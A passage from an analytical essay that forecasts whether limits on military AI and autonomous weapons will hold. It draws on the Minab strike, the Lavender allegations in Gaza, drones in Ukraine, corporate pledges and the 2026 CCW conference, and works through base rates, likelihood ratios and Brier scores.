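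The main cause seems to have been old intelligence. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the school building was once inside the Guards' compound, and that satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. American databases still listed the site as military. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that one analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database.

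It is less certain that AI contributed. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that officials involved in the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg about a series of preventable failures, including overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blames AI for the strike, goes further than what those officials said. Maven let staff build and check target lists in minutes instead of hours. Some staff reportedly expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence about the site, but it did not. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

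CNN's sources gave a somewhat different account. Three of them said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The two accounts may concern different software. If CNN's sources are right, haste was a bigger problem than excessive trust in the software.

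Minab strongly supports the pattern in the Pentagon's files on the war against Islamic State, where bombs nearly always hit what crews aimed at and most mistakes were made earlier. It is much weaker evidence that AI makes such mistakes more common. In 1999 an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people because planners, working without AI, had the wrong location for their target. One known disaster among 13,000 targets also doesn't establish an error rate. Even if 99.9% of the targets were correct, 13 would have been wrong, and no one outside the military has checked the others.

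Defenders of AI can also point to what happened after the strike. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven so that it can reassess old intelligence and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils. Software that checked every target against such sources could plausibly prevent another strike like the one in Minab, and could check faster than people. But Maven can't correct the military's main databases by itself, and commanders would still have to give their staff time to act on a warning. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026), *AI military targeting may move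 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Target generation in Gaza

Israel's use of AI in Gaza is an earlier example of growing target lists. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of Israel's armed forces, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and a new system had produced 100 a day during the 2021 war. Kochavi was praising the system, so his figure may be too high, but officials do not dispute that software greatly increased the number of targets.

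The most serious allegations concern Lavender, which rates people, whereas the Gospel rates buildings. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it after a sample check found it right about 90% of the time. They also said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male, and that the army at times accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant.

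If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of those people were marked by mistake. The army denies using AI to identify militants. It says Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts must examine each target independently. Human Rights Watch has warned that Israel's digital tools in Gaza relied on incomplete data and inexact estimates, according to Foreign Policy In Focus.

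No one has independently confirmed all of the officers' account, but six insiders describing the same practice is fairly good evidence. It fits the record of precision weapons, in which target lists grow and armed forces under pressure accept more civilian deaths. Commanders decided to accept more civilian deaths after the Hamas attack of October 2023, and they could have done so without any software. Gaza is therefore strong evidence that AI will not stop an army from loosening its rules, but it gives little basis for estimating how many people would have died without AI.

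Lavender also shows that a decision-support system may differ little from an autonomous weapon in practice. If an officer has 20 seconds and checks only the target's sex, the officer still approves each attack but relies on the software for nearly all of the judgement. A forecaster whose question depends on human approval should specify what the person has to check.

### AI guidance on drones in Ukraine

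In Ukraine, the best-documented use of AI in weapons is in guidance modules that keep a drone on its pilot's chosen target even if jamming cuts the radio link. In July 2025, the company Auterion said it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits to Ukraine by the end of the year, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other suppliers sell similar modules, but delivery counts in the thousands can make a technology seem more common than it is when an army uses millions of drones.

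Claims that drones have chosen their own targets are harder to confirm. In 2023 the developers of a Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, said that it had carried out some attacks without human oversight. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a new Russian drone, the V2U, could find and select targets by itself. Neither source is independent, since the developers sell the drone and Ukraine is at war with Russia. Both claims are plausible, but neither would count as first use under the model question, which requires a finding by a UN investigation.

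Some of the people building these drones are sceptical of full autonomy. A Ukrainian developer named Matviyuk told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the targets are camouflaged. The companies interviewed also thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high.

This is moderate evidence against the idea that an army in a desperate war will drop human approval as soon as it can. It fits one explanation for why armies limited their use of gas, that they hold back when a weapon doesn't work well enough. But such restraint can end as soon as the software improves, without anyone breaking a promise or leaving a treaty. The spread of these cheap guidance modules fits adoption-capacity theory well.

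### What governments have promised

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons has never required a person to approve every attack, though many people believe that American policy does. The revision of January 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but doesn't say which levels are appropriate. It kept the review by senior officials for new autonomous weapons. In June 2026 the president ordered an update, which was due in September. The order shows that a president can easily reopen such a rule, but it is not by itself evidence that the rule has become looser.

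The directive was also written for weapons, but much of the AI in the Iran war recommended targets for people to approve. A defence bill in the House of Representatives would direct the Pentagon to extend its AI policy to software that influences target development and recommendations to attack, according to Foreign Policy In Focus. The bill would not require the military to suspend a system after an incident like Minab.

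In February 2023 the United States also launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states have endorsed. It isn't legally binding and has no inspectors. States that endorse it say they will train staff to have a "sufficient" understanding of the limits of military AI and to avoid automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. If Bloomberg's sources are right, some staff at Central Command had this problem three years later. But "sufficient" is so vague that no one could prove a breach, and the declaration would fail the clairvoyance test. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a new statement of principles, but the United States and China did not.

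The Pentagon's 2022 plan to reduce civilian harm was more concrete, because it came with staff. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the department cut the staff of its civilian-harm units by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command shrank from ten people to one, by Erfan's account. No civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. The near certainty standard for drones and the American pledge on landmines also changed with the president. These cases strongly support expecting a government's own promises to be fragile, though all three are American.

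### What companies have promised

Companies made some of the clearest pledges of restraint on military AI, and most of them have since loosened theirs.

| Company | Earlier limit | Later conduct |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No use for "military and warfare" | Removed those words in January 2024 but kept a ban on using its services to develop weapons |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | Made an exception for American defence agencies and contractors in November 2024 |
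| Google | No AI for weapons, from June 2018 | Removed the pledge in February 2025 |
| Anthropic | No fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans | Refused to drop either limit in February 2026 |

Google's pledge ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance but allowed other military work. It lasted more than six years, during which military AI became a far bigger business. *The Business of Military AI* (Ayoub, 2026) puts the Pentagon's spending on new technologies in the tens of billions of dollars.

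The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began with a contract from July 2025, when the department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. Anthropic refused to give up its two limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but acknowledged that such weapons might prove important for national defence. The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude in either of the ways Anthropic prohibited, but that the law, not a supplier, should determine what the military may do.

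On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which could shut it out of defence work. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon's classified networks and said it had the same two limits. But the contract language it published barred its models from directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The government can weaken that limit by rewriting the Pentagon's directive.

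American forces began bombing Iran the next day, and Claude, running inside Maven, was reportedly still helping to rank targets. This use didn't necessarily break Anthropic's pledge, because humans approved the strikes. Reuters later reported that Palantir would have to remove Anthropic's technology from Maven.

Three of the four companies loosened their limits, which fits the poor record of pledges that restrict how a weapon is used. Anthropic is a counterexample, since it kept its limits when the government threatened its business, but it is weak evidence for a forecast of how armies will behave. The Pentagon had another supplier the same day, so one company's refusal mainly determines whose software the military uses. A limit shared by every leading company might restrain an army, but nothing so far suggests it would last.

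### The CCW review conference

States could have started replacing these voluntary limits with law at the CCW review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 21 November 2026. They agreed only to have a group of government experts draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The experts will recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, Jurist reported.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Most participating governments argued that existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the same 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiations, which is a weaker commitment, so they may not all sign a strict treaty.

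The United States preferred voluntary norms to an immediate ban. Russia raised procedural objections and said that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. It had argued in an earlier paper that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Ziegler noted that the United States, which opposed the ban, was the world's largest military power and a pioneer in the technology. This fits the history of weapons law, in which states rarely agree to restrict a weapon they are already building and expect to be effective.

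The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward after more than ten years of talks, but the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The Swiss view has some merit, because the experts now must produce a text by a set date. But any state can still block that text, and neither the United States nor Russia has accepted that it should be binding.

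So far the talks closely resemble those on landmines in the mid-1990s. Supporters of the mine ban left the CCW talks and finished their own treaty about 19 months after the CCW adopted weaker rules. If supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons wait until the end of 2028 and then move as fast, they would have one in mid-2030. They could also leave sooner or take the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. The Geneva talks are strong evidence that the main military powers will not accept a binding treaty in the next few years, but much weaker evidence about whether other states will make one without them.

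## Combining the evidence and scoring the forecast

The record of past weapons often gives several base rates for the same event, and they can differ widely. A limit on autonomous weapons has about a 17% chance of holding if it resembles the old rules on submarines, and about a 64% chance if it resembles a complete ban. A forecaster who needs one number has to combine these rates and then adjust the result for recent evidence.

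### Weighting and updating

To combine reference classes, a forecaster gives each one a weight, which is the share of trust placed in that class. The weights add up to 100%. The forecaster then multiplies each class's base rate by its weight and adds the results. For example, a weight of 75% on the submarine class and 25% on complete bans gives 0.75 × 17% + 0.25 × 64%, or about 29%.

All the weights below are judgements, because the reference class problem leaves no formula for setting them. Readers who disagree can substitute their own weights and redo the calculations.

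New evidence comes in through odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 20% is odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence points one way. It is the chance of seeing that evidence if the event is going to happen, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event isn't. The update is then

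new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

and the new probability is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds. A ratio of 1 changes nothing, and a ratio below 1 makes the event less likely. With old odds of 0.25 and a ratio of 2, the new odds are 0.5 and the probability rises from 20% to 33%.

The likelihood ratios below are judgements too. A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice, by using a case in both the base rate and the update, or by multiplying the ratios for several events that had a single cause.

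### Will the CCW adopt a binding instrument by the end of 2028?

The first forecast is whether the parties to the CCW will adopt a legally binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 31 December 2028. Adoption counts even if the protocol isn't yet in force.

The convention has five protocols and has held seven review conferences. Three of the protocols were part of the original deal in 1980. The ICRC dates the other two to 1995, for blinding lasers, and 2003, for unexploded munitions left behind after a war. Counting those two as successes in seven conferences gives (2 + 1) / (7 + 2), or 33%. Including the original three by mistake would give 67%. Only the laser protocol came out of a review conference itself, and counting it alone gives 22%.

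None of these figures quite fits the question, because review conferences come about every five years, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, and the next one falls after the deadline. Three other classes fit better:

| Class | Count | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Two calendar years after an earlier review conference | 1 new protocol in 6 periods | 25% |
| Calendar years since the last new protocol | 0 in 23 | 8% over two years |
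| Weapons for which parties sought new rules after 1980 | 3 of 6 | 50% |

The single success in the first row is the 2003 protocol, which followed the conference of December 2001. The second row uses the same formula as the forecast of severe cyberattacks, 2 / (23 + 2 + 1). The third row covers proposals on which the parties agreed, namely lasers, stricter mine rules and unexploded munitions. It also covers those on which they failed to agree, which were small-calibre bullets, anti-vehicle mines and cluster munitions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) At a Glance*. That row has no deadline and probably leaves out proposals that were dropped early, so it deserves little weight.

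The new evidence is Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" in Geneva in November 2026. The chance of seeing such a refusal now might be 15% if a binding protocol were going to arrive within about two years, and 75% if no protocol were coming. The likelihood ratio is then 0.15 / 0.75, or 0.2.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on periods after a conference (25%) | 30% | 50% | 50% |
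| Weight on years since the last protocol (8%) | 70% | 40% | 20% |
| Weight on weapons considered (50%) | 0% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted average | 13% | 21% | 29% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Forecast | 1% | 5% | 17% |

In the central column, the weighted average of 20.6% is equivalent to odds of 0.26. Multiplying those odds by 0.2 gives odds of 0.052, or a probability of about 5%.

This forecast depends most on the likelihood ratio. With the central weights, changing only the ratio moves the forecast from 3% to 11%, while changing only the weights moves it from 3% to 8%. The high ratio is reasonable for someone who thinks Russia was bargaining. Løvold reports that the head of the Russian delegation said Moscow had sent no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind, but instructions can change. The experts are also now supposed to draft the instrument, a small advance on their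 previous mandate, which was to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UNODA, 2025).

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a way to start talks without consensus. Under Article 8 of the convention, a state can propose a protocol, and if a majority of the parties (65 or more) agree, the UN convenes a negotiating conference. By August 2026, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. However, all the parties must agree before the convention gains a new protocol, so any one of them could still veto the outcome of the talks.

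A treaty made outside the CCW would not count for this question, though it may well be more likely. In February 2007 Norway and other frustrated CCW members opened separate talks on cluster munitions, and they agreed a treaty by May 2008. Uppsala University (2026) finds military AI discouragingly similar to biological weapons, which states banned without any means of checking compliance, but considers the 2007 talks somewhat encouraging. A forecaster should still give little weight to target dates that officials announce. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General urged states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026 (Creutz, 2026, *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*), but they have not even agreed to negotiate one.

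### Will the United States weaken its rule on human judgment by 2030?

The second forecast is whether, before the end of 2030, the Pentagon will drop its directive's requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" or exempt a class of weapons that the directive covered in January 2023. The question includes exemptions because the Pentagon could exempt weapons just by narrowing a definition.

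The requirement dates from 2012 and was kept in the 2023 revision. It was not weakened in the 13 full calendar years from 2013 to 2025, which gives a chance of 5 / (13 + 5 + 1), or 26%, that it will be weakened in the five years from 2026 to 2030.

Other American limits that a president could change alone have been less durable. The near certainty standard for drone strikes, the order to report civilian deaths and the 2022 landmine policy all weakened within five years. Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons and Ford's of herbicides lasted longer. Three of the five therefore weakened within five years, which gives an estimated risk of (3 + 1) / (5 + 2), or 57%. These cases probably exaggerate the risk, because limits that no one changes don't make the news.

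The third class consists of the seven pledges to limit a weapon that stays in service. None of them clearly held, which gives an 89% chance of failure. But those failures were in how armed forces behaved, and this question is about the text of a rule, which a military can leave in print while ignoring it.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the directive's own record (26%) | 70% | 50% | 20% |
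| Weight on other presidential limits (57%) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Weight on pledges about weapons in service (89%) | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Weighted average | 39% | 45% | 57% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| Forecast | 39% | 55% | 77% |

The likelihood ratio covers what the administration has done in 2026. In June the president told the armed forces to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). He also ordered an update of the directive. In October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). All these actions follow from one policy of getting AI into service faster, so they count as one piece of evidence and get a single ratio.

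There is a good argument for keeping that ratio close to 1. "Appropriate" is such a loose word that the Pentagon could field almost any autonomous weapon without changing the rule. Congress may also pass a statute, which a president can't rewrite the way they can a directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports a first step.

Here, too, the ratio matters slightly more than the weights. Changing the ratio alone moves the answer from 45% to 67%, and changing the weights alone moves it from 49% to 67%. Among the weights, the one on the directive's own record has the largest effect. Someone who takes the rule's fourteen years of survival under three presidents as a sign of real support will end up near 40%, while anyone who thinks it survived because it never stopped people from doing what they wanted should expect trouble once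 it does.

### Would a limit survive its first major war?

The third forecast applies only if states agree on a wartime limit on autonomous weapons. It concerns whether the main belligerents will mostly keep to that limit in the first major war between parties to the agreement. "Mostly" allows for a few violations, as Scharre and Lamberth did when they judged success. A forecaster would have to define a major war, perhaps as one with at least 10,000 battle deaths in a year, and name a panel in advance to judge the outcome.

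The past limits give two reference classes, with estimates of 17% for rules that left a weapon in service and 64% for complete bans on use. Neither class focuses on a limit's first big test, so a third class covers the six limits that were in force when a world war began and had their first big test in that war. The ban on expanding bullets largely held in the First World War, and the Geneva Protocol on gas held between the main powers in Europe in the Second World War. The rules on gas shells, merchant ships and undefended towns failed, and the ban on explosive bullets survived only in part. Two clear successes out of six give an estimate of (2 + 1) / (6 + 2), or 38%. Most of these cases also appear in the other two classes, so the three estimates are far from independent.

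| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on rules that left the weapon in service (17%) | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| Weight on limits tested in a world war (38%) | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on complete bans on use (64%) | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| Weighted average | 21% | 28% | 44% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Forecast | 10% | 21% | 44% |

The main new evidence comes from the mine ban, which most members next to Russia left or suspended once they felt threatened. They did so after Scharre and Lamberth finished their list, so using these exits here doesn't count them twice. The exits are more likely in a world where limits fail under threat, which puts the ratio below 1. It shouldn't be far below, because Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left openly and in advance rather than breaking the treaty during a war.

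This time the weights matter more than the ratio. Changing the weights while keeping the central ratio moves the answer from 16% to 36%, while changing only the ratio moves it from 13% to 28%. The most important judgement is how to divide the weight between rules on a weapon in service and complete bans. Every ten percentage points of weight moved from the former to the latter adds about five points to the weighted average.

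That judgement depends mostly on what the treaty says, and nobody has written it yet. The high column would roughly fit a ban on every weapon that selects people as targets, while the low column would fit a list of permitted targets and required precautions. The forecaster should therefore redo this forecast as soon as a draft exists, before looking at anything else.

### What other forecasters expect

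A few public forecasting sites have hosted questions about autonomous weapons. In December 2024, when 46 people had answered crule's question on Metaculus, *Will the United States sign a Treaty*, the forecast was an 11% chance that the United States would sign a ban before 2031. In 2025 it was 5%. The 5% figure matches the central forecast for the CCW, though the United States could allow a protocol to be adopted and not sign it.

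Other questions had small crowds or vague terms:

| Question | Crowd forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Will "slaughterbots" kill at least 50 people outside a military conflict by 2035? | 80% | 59 |
| Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025? | 38% | 124 |
| First lethal strike by generative AI before 2027? | 11% | 5 |

The second, Metaculus' *Assassination by autonomous weapon by 2025?*, had closed but was still unresolved in December 2024. To resolve it, someone has to establish whether a person was in control, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya. The third, Manifold's *Will we see the first lethal strike by generative AI before 2027?*, has unusually careful rules, under which a strike counts even if a person was watching, as long as the software fired before anyone stepped in. But it had only five traders in March 2026, so its price reflected little more than a few people's opinions.

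Metaculus' *FAQ* explains that its community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, often beats any individual, but only if the whole group isn't biased in the same direction. For example, the group was wrong on *Of the top 10 AI companies, how many will pledge* (Anthony, 2018), which asked how many leading companies would promise not to develop lethal autonomous weapons. The 96 forecasters expected about six, but the answer four months after the question opened was two.

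In 2021, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether the American military would acknowledge an autonomous drone strike within a year, and the final crowd forecast was 0%. The forecasters were probably right to expect no announcement, but zero is too low for anything that could physically happen. Laplace's rule never gives a probability of zero, no matter how many failures a forecaster has counted.

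### How long-range military forecasts have done

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, checked 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology by about 2020. The predictions came from a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, a US Army project and a novel. Typical ones were that tanks would fire laser-guided munitions and that swarms of armed drones would destroy large numbers of ground targets.

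Ten senior Army scientists then scored the statements, each scoring only those on subjects they knew. They gave a statement 1 if it was entirely true, 0 if it was not true at all, and a fraction if it was partly true. A technology counted as real if any technologically developed country had built and tested a full system, put it on sale, or used it, even experimentally.

The average score was 76%. Statements about information technology, such as sensors, command systems and cyber warfare, averaged 87%, while those about physical technology, such as weapons, armour and vehicles, averaged 65%. Statements about direct-fire weapons scored lowest, at 50%. The gap between information and physical technology is unlikely to be due to chance. An earlier review of forecasts made in 1967 found a similar gap, with computing and communications scoring far higher than the rest.

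The result is encouraging for forecasts of what military AI will be able to do, but much less useful for forecasts of its adoption and use, which Kott and Perconti deliberately left out of the test. For example, most of the assessors gave full marks to the statement that a tank, gun or mortar would operate without a crew, although hardly any army relied on such a weapon in 2018.

The scoring had other limits, some of which could have lowered the forecasters' score and others raised it. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research succeeds" became a flat prediction, which was harder to get right. Scoring in 2018 also gave the forecasts two fewer years to come true. But Kott and Perconti dropped statements too vague to assess, and all ten assessors were civilian employees of the US Army, who may have had a generous view of their own field's progress. Nobody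 counted the technologies that the forecasters had missed, which Kott and Perconti considered perhaps the most serious limitation.

The choice of test can greatly affect how often forecasts count as successful. Kott and Perconti cite a study by Fye and colleagues that required the event to happen close to the predicted year. Only 14% of technology forecasts for eleven or more years ahead passed. A forecast that something will happen somewhere in the world by 2020 is much easier to meet.

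Kott (2019) also argues, in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, that armed forces should make and check such forecasts continuously. He thinks they could have foreseen in the 1990s that the technology for the Army's Future Combat System, an ambitious modernisation programme that failed, was decades away. That is plausible, but such things look obvious in hindsight.

Forecasts of who would get nuclear weapons did much worse. Experts in the 1960s commonly expected 25 to 30 nuclear states within a few decades, but there are nine today. They were mostly right about which countries could build a bomb, but many of those countries did not want one or accepted an ally's protection instead. A crude outside view would have done better. Four states had tested a weapon in the 18 years to 1963. Extending that pace for another 20 years would have predicted about eight nuclear states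 by 1983, and the actual number was seven or eight, depending on whether India's single test in 1974 counts.

The high forecasts of the number of nuclear-armed states were partly warnings, and they helped to build support for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. If the treaty kept that number down, the forecasters were less wrong than they look. Still, their error is a reason not to assume that every state able to buy autonomous weapons will do so. Always guessing lower wouldn't fix the problem, because the curve that best fitted the early numbers for armed drones produced a forecast that was too low.

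### Keeping score

The usual way to grade a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25. Some sites add up the squares for both "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so scores are only comparable if they were calculated the same way.

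The 5% forecast for a binding CCW protocol scores (0.05 − 0)², or 0.0025, if there is no protocol by the end of 2028, and (0.05 − 1)², or about 0.90, if there is one. A more cautious forecast of 20% would score 0.04 or 0.64, respectively. Forecasting 5% instead of 20% therefore improves the score by about 0.04 if there is no protocol but worsens it by about 0.26 if there is one, so a more extreme forecast helps only when the forecaster really is that sure.

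Suppose, for simplicity, that 76% of the 1990s forecasts were true and the rest false. A person who had been certain of every one would have a Brier score of 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. For the physical technologies, certainty would score 0.35, which is worse than answering 50%. Saying 76% for every statement would have scored 0.18. Expressing doubt would have improved the score, so the forecasters' original caveats, which Kott and Perconti had to remove, had some value.

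One score is almost no evidence of skill, and the three forecasts here can't produce many. The third will produce a score only if there is a treaty and then a war. A forecaster can get feedback before 2028 by adding smaller questions with earlier dates, such as whether the experts' 2027 draft will contain the word "prohibitions", and comparing the average score with the score from using base rates alone. If forecasts adjusted for new evidence don't score better than the base rates over a few dozen questions, the adjustments are probably making the forecasts worse.

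### Signs of a bad forecast

Most bad forecasts are recognisable long before the outcome is known:

- The forecaster picked the reference class after settling on the answer. A supporter of a treaty can get 67% from the CCW's five protocols and seven conferences, and an opponent can get 8% from the years since 2003. It helps to ask which other classes the forecaster tried, and why those lost.
- One vivid case stands in for a sample. The Minab school strike and the ban on blinding lasers both come up constantly in arguments about military AI, but neither is a base rate.
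- There is no end date. "Autonomous weapons will eventually be banned" can never be wrong, and neither could most of the warnings of a cyber Pearl Harbor.
- There is no stated sensitivity. A bare 21% for a limit surviving its first major war looks precise, but reasonable changes to the judgements behind it give anything from 10% to 44%. If a forecaster can't say which assumption would change the answer most, they probably haven't tried changing any.
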